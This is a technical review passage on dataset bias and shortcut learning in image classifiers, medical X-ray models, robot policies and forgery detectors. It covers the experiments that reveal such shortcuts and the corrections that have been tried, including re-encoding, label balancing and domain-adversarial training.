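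Ten clusters are also very few for collections that show hundreds of kinds of object. If A and B each covered 50 subjects, A outdoors and B indoors, separating every subject in each dataset would take 100 clusters. With ten, each cluster could contain several complete subjects from both datasets, in which case NMI would be zero. Even 100 perfect clusters would give an NMI of only 2 × 1/(1 + 6.64) ≈ 26%.

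Clustering isn't automatically free of artifacts either. *Sanitized Clustering Against Confounding Bias* describes how differences in sources or collection conditions can disturb a cluster analysis. If such a difference is large enough in the embedding, K-means will group images by it, with or without labels. *Is Unsupervised Clustering Somehow Truer?* (2024) discusses a related claim, debated by philosophers of science, that clustering is better justified than supervised classification. The practical difficulty for YCD is that clustering finds the largest differences in an embedding, while dataset bias can consist of many smaller ones.

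### The super-resolution control

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested whether their method is unaffected by image size. They enlarged DataComp images with SwinIR, a network that fills in plausible fine detail, and tried to separate the enlarged images from the originals. The two sets have the same content, so a purely semantic measure should score 50%.

| Method | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 95.36% |
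| Linear probe | 76.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.27% |
| Clustering | 50.01% |

The fine-tuned network reached 95%, so a classifier can easily separate two sets that differ only in processing. But SwinIR may leave its own traces, so this result does not apply directly to ordinary resizing. The linear probe reached 77%, which shows that frozen DINOv2 embeddings still contain traces of the processing. Ramos and colleagues likewise found that self-supervised encoders retain some information about processing, though less than other encoders do.

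Clustering scored at chance, which Saleknia and Sabokrou see as its main advantage. But the problem with dogs and cars applies here too. Every original has an enlarged copy, and the two embeddings are probably close together. Clusters that divide the images by subject will put both in the same group, which gives a score of 50%. The probe detected a clear difference in the embeddings that clustering did not detect at all.

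Missing a difference is useful when the difference is an artifact, but clustering could also miss differences in content. A positive control would show whether it misses moderate ones. For example, one could test it on two sets of images with the same subjects and file sizes, one photographed indoors and the other outdoors. If clustering scored near 50% on these too, we could infer little about content from its low score on YCD.

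### Weighing content against image size

The other studies include results where an image's original size is much less likely to reveal its source. These studies used different amounts of training data from Saleknia and Sabokrou's, so the table includes those amounts.

| What the classifier receives | Training images per dataset | YCD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short captions | 1 million | 63.8% |
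| Long captions | 1 million | 66.1% |
| Images generated from short captions | 1 million | 58.1% |
| Images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 1 million | 68.4% |
| Images resized through 112 pixels, pretrained networks | 10,000 | 68–72% |
| Ordinary images, network trained from scratch | 10,000 | 72.4% |
| Ordinary images, pretrained networks | 10,000 | 84–87% |
| Ordinary images, network trained from scratch | 1 million | 84.7% |

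The captions are the clearest evidence against the claim that the datasets have nearly the same content. Unless the captioner's wording reveals much about the images' original size, a classifier can reach at least about 64–66% accuracy from content alone. The clustering score of 47% therefore seems to considerably underestimate the difference in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou criticise Zeng and colleagues for treating high accuracy as evidence of semantic bias, but they do not discuss the caption results.

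They also don't address the result at 32 × 32 pixels. Images originally 100 and 640 pixels wide both have more than enough detail to fill a row of 32, so softness no longer reveals which was larger. Some trace of the original size could survive if the resizing program skipped pixels instead of averaging them, which leaves jagged edges. But the softness of enlarged images, the most obvious resolution artifact, cannot explain the 68.4%.

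On the other hand, the texture test and the super-resolution control show that networks can use traces of size and processing without relying on content. Liu and He's tests with noise and colour changes did not rule this out, and neither did their 500-pixel limit, which leaves small images unchanged.

The different amounts of training make it hard to apply one study's results to the other's networks. Saleknia and Sabokrou's networks processed about 900,000 images in training, counting repeats, while Liu and He's processed about 384 million. A network trained briefly may rely on the cues that are easiest to learn, and one trained for longer may also use subtler cues from content or processing. Nobody has tested the textures on a network trained on a million images per dataset.

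Pretraining complicates the comparison further. With 10,000 images per dataset, Saleknia and Sabokrou's pretrained networks scored 12 to 14 points higher than Liu and He's network, which was trained from scratch. Pretraining on ImageNet's objects may have helped the networks recognise content, but it also gives a network detectors for edges and texture, which would help it find traces of an image's original size. The studies may also differ in how they resized images. Liu and He preserved the proportions, while Saleknia and Sabokrou report only that they resized images to 224 × 224 pixels. If this stretched or squashed the images, the distortion would have provided another cue by revealing their original shape.

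The captions and small images show that the datasets differ enough in visible content to identify an image's source about two times in three. The textures show that classifiers trained on ordinary images respond to original size. Neither result shows which cue contributes more to a classifier's 85% accuracy, and the two cues may often point to the same answer, as with a small picture of a mug on a white background, which resembles DataComp in both content and size.

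### Experiments that could decide the question

One experiment would match the datasets on original image size. The researchers would group images by width and height, take equal numbers from each dataset within every group, and train a new classifier. If a group contained 8,000 DataComp images, 3,000 YFCC images and 500 CC images, they would keep 500 from each dataset. Width and height would then be unrelated to the source, so a classifier that used only these would score 33.3%.

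The matched sample could be quite unrepresentative. CC's collection rule excludes images of 400 pixels or less, and one copy of YFCC contains no image whose shorter side is 512 pixels or more. If both limits applied, the researchers would have to discard every small DataComp image and every large CC image, and the discarded images may show different things from those that remain. They would need to compare the matched sample with a random sample of the same size. If accuracy was 84% on the random sample and 82% on the matched one, size would be largely unnecessary for the task. A fall to 66% would suggest that much of the drop came from removing the size differences, although some could come from the change in content.

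Matching would still leave differences in compression, sharpening and earlier resizing. For example, a DataComp file that is 450 pixels wide may have been enlarged from a 100-pixel thumbnail. Shrinking all the matched images to the same small size and then saving them at the same low quality would reduce these differences, but it would also remove some of the images' content.

Matching shows how well a network can do without size, but the network may then use cues that the ordinary classifier ignored. To test what the ordinary classifier uses, researchers could shrink YFCC and CC photographs to 100 pixels, apply the usual resizing and, without retraining the classifier, count how many it assigns to DataComp. A street full of people would still have content typical of YFCC but a size typical of DataComp. If most answers changed to DataComp, the classifier would be relying heavily on size or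 the softness that comes with it, whereas if most stayed the same, content or some other cue would matter more. Running the test on networks trained with 10,000 and with a million images per dataset would show whether reliance on size changes with the amount of training data.

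## How a source signature becomes a shortcut

A model trained to detect a disease can use any difference between hospitals that helps it predict the diagnosis. Hospitals may differ in the size of their images, the markers in the corners of their X-rays or the patients they treat. Saleknia and Sabokrou consider image size the main cue in web datasets. Such a shortcut is possible when the training data come from several sources, the label is more common in some of them than in others, and the image contains enough information to recognise its source.

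### An example with two hospitals

Suppose that a developer pools equal numbers of X-rays from hospital A, where 90% of the images show a disease, and hospital B, where 10% do. A model recognises the hospital 85% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, and diagnoses the disease whenever it takes an image to be from A. It is right if it recognises the hospital and the patient has the more common diagnosis there, or if it mistakes the hospital and the patient has the less common one:

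accuracy = 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%

The model reaches 78% accuracy without using any sign of the disease, and testing it on held-out images from the same pool would not reveal this. At a new hospital where half of the images show the disease, its accuracy is 50%, because whether it mistakes an image for one from A is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. If the new hospital's images look like A's but only 10% show the disease, accuracy falls to 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 22%.

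The shortcut disappears if the disease is equally common in A and B, as it did when each dataset supplied half of the cats and half of the dogs. With a disease rate of 50% in each hospital, the same rule scores 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 50%.

A real X-ray also contains signs of the disease. Suppose one such sign gives the right diagnosis 75% of the time in both hospitals, with errors unrelated to the model's errors about the source. When the sign and the source point to different diagnoses, the source is more often right in this pool, so the most accurate yes-or-no rule uses only the source. That rule scores 78% in the pool and 50% at the new hospital, where the sign alone would score 75%. If the sign were right 85% of the time, the best rule would follow the sign instead. Shortcuts are therefore a greater risk for diagnoses that are hard to make from the image.

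A model that works only in hospitals A and B, with unchanged rates of disease, will make fewer errors overall if it takes an image's source hospital into account. But knowing the hospital does not help a doctor at A decide which of A's patients are ill.

### Sources that a model can recognise

A classifier or linear probe that identifies an image's source shows only that the image or its features contain information about the source. To show that a model trained for another task uses this information, researchers have to examine that model's own predictions. They can test whether the predictions change when they vary the correlation between source and label in the training data or alter the source cue in an image. They can also check whether the model's errors vary with the source.

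Medical images are usually very easy to trace to their source. The near-perfect recognition of four chest X-ray datasets reported in 2025 had a precedent in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network identified the correct source for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana.

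One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could identify the source without it. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 sampled NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

A single hospital can also contain several sources. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted brightness, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency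 department), so all three conditions for a shortcut were present here.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found hospital signatures in even smaller areas. They trained networks to identify which of four chest X-ray datasets an image came from, using only its central 8 × 8 pixels, enlarged to the usual input size. Accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. It was 99.6% when the networks only had to separate MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest. A square this small can show very little anatomy, so the signature is probably low-level.

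A classifier can identify a scan's source even without seeing its pixels. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, ran the "Name That Dataset" test on 17 collections of brain scans. They gave a random forest classifier only 55 volumes of brain structures and 70 measurements of cortical thickness, which a standard program had computed from each scan. It named the right collection for 71.5% of healthy people's scans. Guessing would give 5.9%, or 7.8% after allowing for the collections' different sizes.

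Part of this accuracy comes from differences in who the studies recruited. One collection covers children of about ten and another covers adults with an average age of 74, and a classifier given only each person's age and sex scored 37.9%. Wachinger and colleagues attribute the rest to other sources of bias, such as scanners and measurement. The main classifier could also distinguish the two parts of an autism study, although their participants were of similar ages.

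This experiment shows only that a network can identify the source, but the collections meet the other conditions too. In ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease, 68% of the participants count as diseased. The figure is 35% in AIBL, its Australian counterpart, and zero in IXI, a collection of healthy people. If a developer pooled the three to train an Alzheimer's detector, the diagnosis would be correlated with the source.

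Some pooled medical datasets have no easily detectable shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that check whether a property such as sharpness or contrast separates patients with COVID-19 from those without it. They detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Two of those three came from several institutions, so pooling does not by itself produce these shortcuts. The three datasets could still contain shortcuts based on other properties.

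### Pneumonia rates at two hospitals

Zech and colleagues also trained networks to detect pneumonia. They measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to be moved. The labelling rules also differed, since the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A difference in labelling can therefore create the same kind of shortcut as a difference in disease.

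Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This follows almost directly from the rates. If tied images count as half right, the AUC of such a ranking is

(share of positives from Mount Sinai + share of negatives from NIH)/2

In the full data these shares are 91% and 80%, which gives about 0.86.

A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images. Within each hospital, its AUC was close to that of a network trained on that hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802 for Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 for NIH). The high combined score therefore came mainly from ranking Mount Sinai's images above NIH's.

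This does not prove that the network had learned a link between hospital and disease. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's images, which could not have learned that link, also reached an AUC of 0.862 on the combined test set. That network may have given Mount Sinai's images higher scores because those patients really were more ill. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC of the three on the Indiana images, 0.815, but this comparison is imprecise because only 39 of those images were positive.

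In a more informative experiment, Zech and colleagues changed the pneumonia rates directly. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied from sample to sample. They trained a network on each sample and tested it on new images from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The table adds the AUC that would result from predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, if the test images had the same rates as the training sample.

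| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that the networks used the source signature. The AUC on the two hospitals rose whichever hospital had more of the cases, as it would if each network had learned which hospital had more pneumonia. If the networks had only been responding to more serious illness at Mount Sinai, the AUC should have fallen when most cases came from NIH.

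The evidence of harm at a new hospital is weaker. The AUC on the Indiana images was lower for every unequal sample than for the balanced one, but the uncertainty is large because only 39 of the images were positive. The 95% interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest AUC, 0.641, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced sample. The improvement on the two training hospitals clearly did not carry over to a third.

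### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. This is the two-hospital example at its most extreme, with disease rates of 100% and 0%. A model that recognised the source 85% of the time would diagnose 85% of such images correctly, and one that always recognised it would seem perfect.

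In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer misleading differences. Its positive images came from several hospitals and its negative ones from a single hospital, and the two groups were collected at different times.

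Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset also did well on its test images and poorly on the first dataset. Using images from one region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network was not the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted visible signs of COVID-19. This tested the possibility that the Spanish images were harder to classify because some people with a positive laboratory test have no such signs on an X-ray.

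Altering images gave the most direct evidence that the network used source differences. DeGrave and colleagues took a positive and a negative image and swapped their left/right markers, whose style differed between sources. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

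These changes did not alter the lungs, so the network must have used the markers and the position of the shoulders. Each test altered only one or two images, so the tests do not show how much the network relied on these features across the whole dataset. Other methods gave broader support for the result. Maps of the regions that most influenced the network often highlighted the markers and the edges of the image. A second network, trained to make negative images look positive and vice versa, often changed the same features. It also changed the lungs in a medically plausible way, which suggests that the images also contained genuine signs of disease that a network could learn.

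DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They argue that even the half that remained on the other dataset may depend partly on shortcuts, since some cues, such as the patient's position, differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. This is plausible, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show exactly how much performance came from shortcuts, because a network may also recognise genuine signs less well in images from unfamiliar machines.

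### Adding data from a second hospital

Developers often add data from another hospital to make a model more general. Compton and colleagues tested when this backfires, using the four X-ray datasets described above and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They first trained a network on one hospital's images and tested it on images from that hospital and a second one. They then added the second hospital's images to the training data and repeated the test.

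Each test had four groups, the people with and without the disease at each hospital. The score was worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. A model that predicted disease for everyone at hospital A and no one at hospital B would score zero, even if its overall accuracy were high.

Adding training images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings (43%), even though the added images came from a hospital in the test. When Compton and colleagues kept the total number of training images constant, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so having more images was of some benefit in itself.

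To see whether the hospital was responsible, they divided the test images by whether a pure shortcut would classify them correctly. If the disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, the shortcut is right for A's patients with the disease and B's patients without it, and wrong for everyone else. A model that starts using the shortcut should become more accurate on the first group and less accurate on the second. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings with a lower score.

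Adding a hospital with few cases could also make a network less likely to diagnose the disease anywhere. That would lower accuracy for people with the disease and raise it for people without it at both hospitals, whether or not the network used the source. This shift could occasionally produce the same pattern, but there is no obvious reason it would do so in most settings. The 37 cases are good evidence that networks use the source, though less direct than experiments that change the disease rates or exchange markers.

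More data almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often reduced it for pneumonia, even though the rates of both differed greatly between hospitals. Pneumonia was also harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%, compared with 36% for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network gains more from recognising the hospital when the disease itself is hard to see, as in the example with a 75% sign. They also give other possible reasons, such as different labelling rules.

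### Robots trained on pooled demonstrations

The same problem affects models that control robots. A generalist robot policy is a network that turns camera images, usually with a written instruction, into a robot's movements. Developers train such policies on demonstrations from many laboratories. Here the label is the action, and the camera's position, the table or the background can identify the source. If one laboratory always films cups from the left and another always films spoons from the right, the camera's position predicts the task.

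Xing, Luo and colleagues (*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a widely used collection of over a million robot demonstrations. They compared the first image of each demonstration using DINOv2 and SigLIP embeddings. Images within one laboratory's dataset were much more alike than those within ordinary image datasets, and different laboratories' datasets formed separate groups with little overlap. The written instructions differed less between datasets than the images did, because many laboratories had robots pick things up or open and close them.

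To describe how this links scene and task, Xing and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI), the measure that Saleknia and Sabokrou applied to clusters. Suppose that two equally large datasets share no tasks and no camera positions, and that task and camera position are independent within each dataset. Then

NMI = 4/(4 + C)

where C is the sum of four entropies, for the tasks and the camera positions in each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and NMI is 100%, so the camera position determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and NMI falls to 33%.

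Although the percentage is lower, the camera position still reveals exactly which dataset a demonstration came from, which is one bit of information. But with four tasks per dataset, that bit is no longer enough to choose the action, so the policy has to learn something else, such as what the instruction means.

Xing and colleagues then built pairs of small datasets in a simulator. The two datasets in each pair had different ranges of camera positions and different object positions. They trained policies on both datasets together, then tested them with the camera positions of one and the object positions of the other. When each dataset had little variety, or the two differed greatly, the policies failed every test and tended to carry out the task that had gone with the camera position in training. They began to succeed when the datasets were more varied or more similar to each other. However,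 more object positions did not help a policy that received no written instructions.

More variety can also make a policy rely more on the shortcut. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, one policy's success rate fell to zero. Each position now identified a single task, so the policy could ignore the instruction again.

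The same behaviour appeared in a real robot arm controlled by π₀, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. The researchers trained π₀ further on two objects, each filmed by a different camera, then swapped the cameras. π₀ completed the requested task in only 20% of tests, and observers rated its tendency to go by the camera instead of the request at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers added demonstrations of a third object filmed by both cameras, this score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%. Some of the improvement may come from having more demonstrations, but the result fits the simulations.

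These experiments show that the policies both detected and used the source signature, because the researchers controlled the link between camera and task and then broke it. The evidence for policies trained on the whole of OXE is less specific. In a simulated test, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, and all of them consistently picked up a cola can, a task from a different laboratory's dataset. They were clearly not following the instruction, but Xing and colleagues say they have not identified which cues such policies use.

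### Whether source recognition is harmless in pretraining

One might object that none of this matters for a general-purpose encoder, because it is not trained to make a particular diagnosis and so there is no label for the source to predict. An encoder has to represent many properties of an image, and a later classifier can ignore those it does not need. Learning to identify the source even gave Liu and He's networks features that helped with object recognition.

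An encoder can contain information about an image's source without having learned a shortcut. Compton and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of their disease networks and could distinguish all four hospitals almost perfectly, even when the network had been trained on images from only one of them. That network could not have learned any link between disease and hospital, because all its training images had the same source. In the tests by Ramos and colleagues, object recognition also remained close to normal when compression and other processing varied at random.

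The risk returns when someone uses the encoder for a task in which source and label are linked. In tests by Ramos and colleagues, accuracy fell when an image's processing conflicted with the object shown. They also point out that developers usually keep foundation models frozen after pretraining, which preserves any sensitivity to processing traces along with the useful knowledge. A classifier trained on a frozen embedding can then use the source without learning how to detect it.

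The source may even be easier to use than the disease. Compton and colleagues could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the networks' embeddings, but they could predict the disease from the same embeddings with only 70–80% accuracy, even though the networks had been trained to recognise disease. If hospital and disease are correlated in a new training set, training strongly favours a classifier that uses the hospital.

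Pretraining did not prevent shortcuts in the other studies either. Zech, DeGrave, Compton and their colleagues all started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and π₀ had been trained on many kinds of robot data before it learned to follow the camera. Broad pretraining is therefore not a reliable defence against shortcuts, though it may not have caused them, since the later training data contained the misleading links.

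Pretraining also often has labels, contrary to the objection's assumption. Image-text models learn to match images with captions, and robot policies learn to predict actions. Links between source and label can therefore arise in pretraining too, and experiments by Stojnić and colleagues showed that such links can make a network retain more traces of processing.

It is harder to judge from these studies how much this matters for current medical foundation models, because the disease networks described here date from 2018 to 2023 and their developers adapted them to particular diagnoses. A direct test would repeat the pneumonia experiment with a frozen medical encoder, varying the disease rates at two hospitals and training only a small classifier on the embeddings. If performance at a third hospital fell as the rates diverged, the classifier would be using the source, whereas steady performance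 would mean that the encoded source was harmless for that task.

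## Checks and corrections for reliance on the source

In pooled medical datasets, source and label are correlated because hospitals treat different patients. The correlation can be stronger in benchmarks for detecting forged or generated images, where the positive images come from editing programs or image generators and the negative ones come from cameras. The two classes often have different file histories, so a detector can score well by recognising how a file was stored.

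### File formats in forgery and generated-image benchmarks

CASIA v2.0, a benchmark for detecting edited photographs, contains 7,491 authentic images and 5,123 tampered ones. Of the tampered images, 3,059 are TIFF files, while every authentic image is a JPEG or BMP file. In *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Compression-History Forgery Screening*, Mandala (2026) measured how well file properties alone predict the label, using the AUC for ranking tampered images above authentic ones. A rule that flags every TIFF file catches 60% of the tampered images and no authentic ones, so its AUC is (0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.80. A classifier that used all the metadata, but no pixel data, reached 0.924. Image dimensions and file size gave 0.919 without the format.

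Mandala's own detector looks for traces of compression. It resaves each image at seven JPEG quality settings, measures how much the pixels change, and passes these and other measurements to a set of decision trees. A region pasted in from another picture may have a different compression history and so change by a different amount from its surroundings.

| Images used | AUC |
|---|---|
| All images in their original formats | 0.971 |
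| JPEG files only | 0.990 |
| JPEG files only, with no source picture shared between training and test | 0.976 |
| All images re-encoded at JPEG quality 95 | 0.952 |
| All images re-encoded at JPEG quality 85 | 0.835 |
| All images re-encoded at JPEG quality 75 | 0.842 |

The detector did better without the TIFF files, so it did not need them. The drop after re-encoding could mean that the detector lost a shortcut, or that re-encoding erased genuine evidence of forgery. Mandala argues for the second explanation because the method depends on compression traces, but the scores are consistent with both.

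Keeping only JPEG files doesn't make their histories equal either, because the people who made the forgeries may have saved them all with the same program and settings. One result suggests that something like this happened with CASIA. A copy-move forgery, which copies part of a picture to another place in the same picture, need not create any mismatch in compression. Yet the detector found CASIA's copy-move forgeries with an AUC of 0.992, but scored 0.499, no better than guessing, on those in another dataset, CoMoFoD. Mandala concludes that the way CASIA's makers edited the images left compression traces. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise how CASIA was made as well as signs of forgery.

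Generated-image benchmarks can have the same problem even when all files share a format and size. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, all 1024 × 1024-pixel JPEGs. A JPEG file's header contains its quantisation table, the list of step sizes used to compress it. In the first 250 images of each class, all the real photographs had one table and all the synthetic faces had another, so a program could separate these images perfectly by reading the headers. The step sizes added up to 1,483 for the real photographs and 375 for the synthetic faces, which means the real photographs were compressed much more.

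The best single detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces. On 80 screenshots from another collection, its AUC was 0.456, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.59. Taking a screenshot puts real and generated pictures through similar processing, so a detector that relied on compression would fail on them. A detector that recognised only the traces of older generators like StyleGAN would also fail. Singh and colleagues point out that re-encoding both sets of faces identically and rescoring them would help separate these explanations, but they have not done so.

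*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that detectors use such differences. In GenImage, a large benchmark with images from eight generators, the natural images are JPEG files from ImageNet and the generated ones are uncompressed. Grommelt and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images and then compressed the test images. At quality 95, compression that people hardly notice, average accuracy was 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the detectors classified many generated images as natural.

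Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers ran a control on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. The detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of these photographs as natural. It classified 94.8% correctly after compression at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60, so compression alone pushed its answers towards "natural".

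Image size had a similar effect. Grommelt and colleagues tested for it using detectors trained on equally compressed images, so that differences in compression would not hide it. A detector trained on BigGAN's images, which are 128 × 128 pixels, classified most natural photographs correctly but did worse on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector, trained on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, did worse on large photographs. All the images had the same dimensions when they reached the network, so the detectors must have responded to traces of the original size or to content that correlates with it.

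### Checks for a usable source signature

**Metadata-only baseline.** The tester collects everything available without decoding the pixels, such as format, dimensions, file size and quantisation table, and trains a simple classifier to predict the task's label from it. If the classifier scores well, file handling predicts the label, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a detector has learned the task, although a detector working on pixels may not use the same cue. A low score does not rule out traces of file handling in the pixels. Grommelt and colleagues list one benchmark whose makers took natural images that were mostly JPEG files, resized them to 256 × 256 pixels and saved them as PNG. The generated images have the same format and dimensions, but the natural images' pixels can retain traces of the earlier compression.

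In a background-only baseline, the tester trains the classifier on parts of the image that should contain no evidence for the label, as Shamir did with the walls behind people's faces. A high score shows that the background predicts the label, but the tester still has to identify the cue, because it may be one that also holds outside the dataset, such as the water around boats. A low score does not rule out cues that are missing from a small patch, such as the position of a marker. The check is unsuitable for wholly generated images, because the generator produces the background too.

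**Source classification within one label.** An ordinary source classifier can succeed by recognising the label. In the earlier example, 90% of hospital A's X-rays and 10% of hospital B's show a disease. A perfect disease detector could answer "A" for every ill patient and "B" for every healthy one, and it would be right 90% of the time even if the hospitals' images were otherwise identical. To prevent this, the tester can use only healthy patients, with equal numbers from each hospital, and then repeat the test with only ill patients. The disease detector would then score 50%, so a classifier that scores higher is using another difference between the hospitals. That difference may still be medical, since one hospital's patients may be older or more seriously ill. The test also doesn't show whether a diagnostic model uses the difference.

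**Testing on a source left out of training.** The developer trains the model on all sources but one, tests it on the remaining source and repeats this for each source in turn. This measures how well the model works on a new source, which matters most to users elsewhere, but it does not explain a poor result, since the new source may use different labelling rules or contain harder cases. A good result can also mislead if the new source has the same shortcut. In the faces that Singh and colleagues used, the real images were more strongly compressed than the synthetic ones, as in GenImage. A detector that had learned from GenImage to treat strongly compressed images as real would therefore also do well on these faces.

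Results depend heavily on how strictly the developer separates the sources. When Mandala kept images with a shared source picture on the same side of the split, the AUC fell only from 0.990 to 0.976. On Columbia, a separate dataset of spliced images, the AUC was 0.708. The stricter split prevented the detector from recognising individual source pictures, but the images on both sides still came from CASIA.

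Testers can also use several test sets that lack different shortcuts. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses one set in which neither class has been JPEG-compressed, and another in which the generated images are compressed at about the same quality as the real ones. Other sets contain images generated from descriptions of the real images, which reduces differences in content. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) separates its results by whether the real images in a dataset are compressed. If a detector does well only where they are, it probably relies on compression.

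None of these checks is as direct as altering a single cue, as Grommelt and colleagues did when they compressed the face photographs.

### Re-encoding and resizing

The simplest correction is to give all images the same format, compression and size before training. The developer must process images the same way when the model is in use, or the model will receive files unlike those it was trained on.

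Saving every image at the same JPEG quality still leaves a difference, because a photograph that was already a JPEG has now been compressed twice and a generated PNG only once. Grommelt and colleagues similarly object that random compression during training, a common way to make detectors more robust, makes the two classes' quality settings overlap more but does not make them equal.

One of the detectors that Singh and colleagues tested re-saves every input at quality 100 as a safeguard, but this mild setting should leave most traces of earlier compression intact. A stronger setting removes more of them, but also removes evidence that the task may need.

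Resizing has a similar weakness, because traces of the original size can remain. Grommelt and colleagues therefore selected natural images about as large as the generated ones, between 450 and 550 pixels on each side for generators that produce 512 × 512 pixels. They cropped all the images to 450 pixels before scaling them to 224. They also chose natural images saved at JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated ones at the same setting, so that both classes had similar processing.

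### Balancing labels across sources

Balancing leaves the signature in the images but stops it from predicting the label. If hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 X-rays, the pool contains:

| | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The developer can keep 1,000 images from each group, which makes the disease equally common in both hospitals but discards 80% of the data. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the images and give each one from the small groups nine times the weight, but the model still has only 1,000 healthy patients from hospital A to learn from and may memorise them.

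Neither method works if one source has no images with a given label, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. Balancing also covers only the labels the developer has recorded. If most of A's pneumonia cases are severe and most of B's are mild, the source still predicts severity. For generated images, Grommelt and colleagues balanced content as well, by taking equal numbers of natural and generated images from each ImageNet class.

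### Adversarial removal of source information

Another approach is to train an encoder so that its output no longer reveals the source. Khosla and colleagues had tried to separate shared from dataset-specific weights on top of fixed descriptors. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, changed the features themselves. They train three parts together: an encoder, a label classifier that uses the encoder's output to predict the label, and a source classifier that uses the same output to predict where the image came from. The combined objective is

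E = label loss − λ × source loss

Each loss is high when its classifier does badly. Training adjusts the encoder and the label classifier to make E small, and adjusts the source classifier to make E large. The source classifier therefore gets better at recognising the source, while the encoder changes to make the source harder to recognise but keep the label predictable. λ sets how much weight hiding the source has in the encoder's training.

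In ordinary training, a correction signal passes backwards through the network and is used to adjust each layer to reduce the loss. Ganin and colleagues place a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the source classifier. This layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the returning signal by −1, so training improves the source classifier while making the encoder's features less useful for identifying the source.

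Their method needs labels from only one dataset. The source classifier uses unlabelled images from the other dataset, on which the developer wants to use the model. This is useful when labelling is expensive, but without those labels the developer may not know whether the two datasets have the same label rates.

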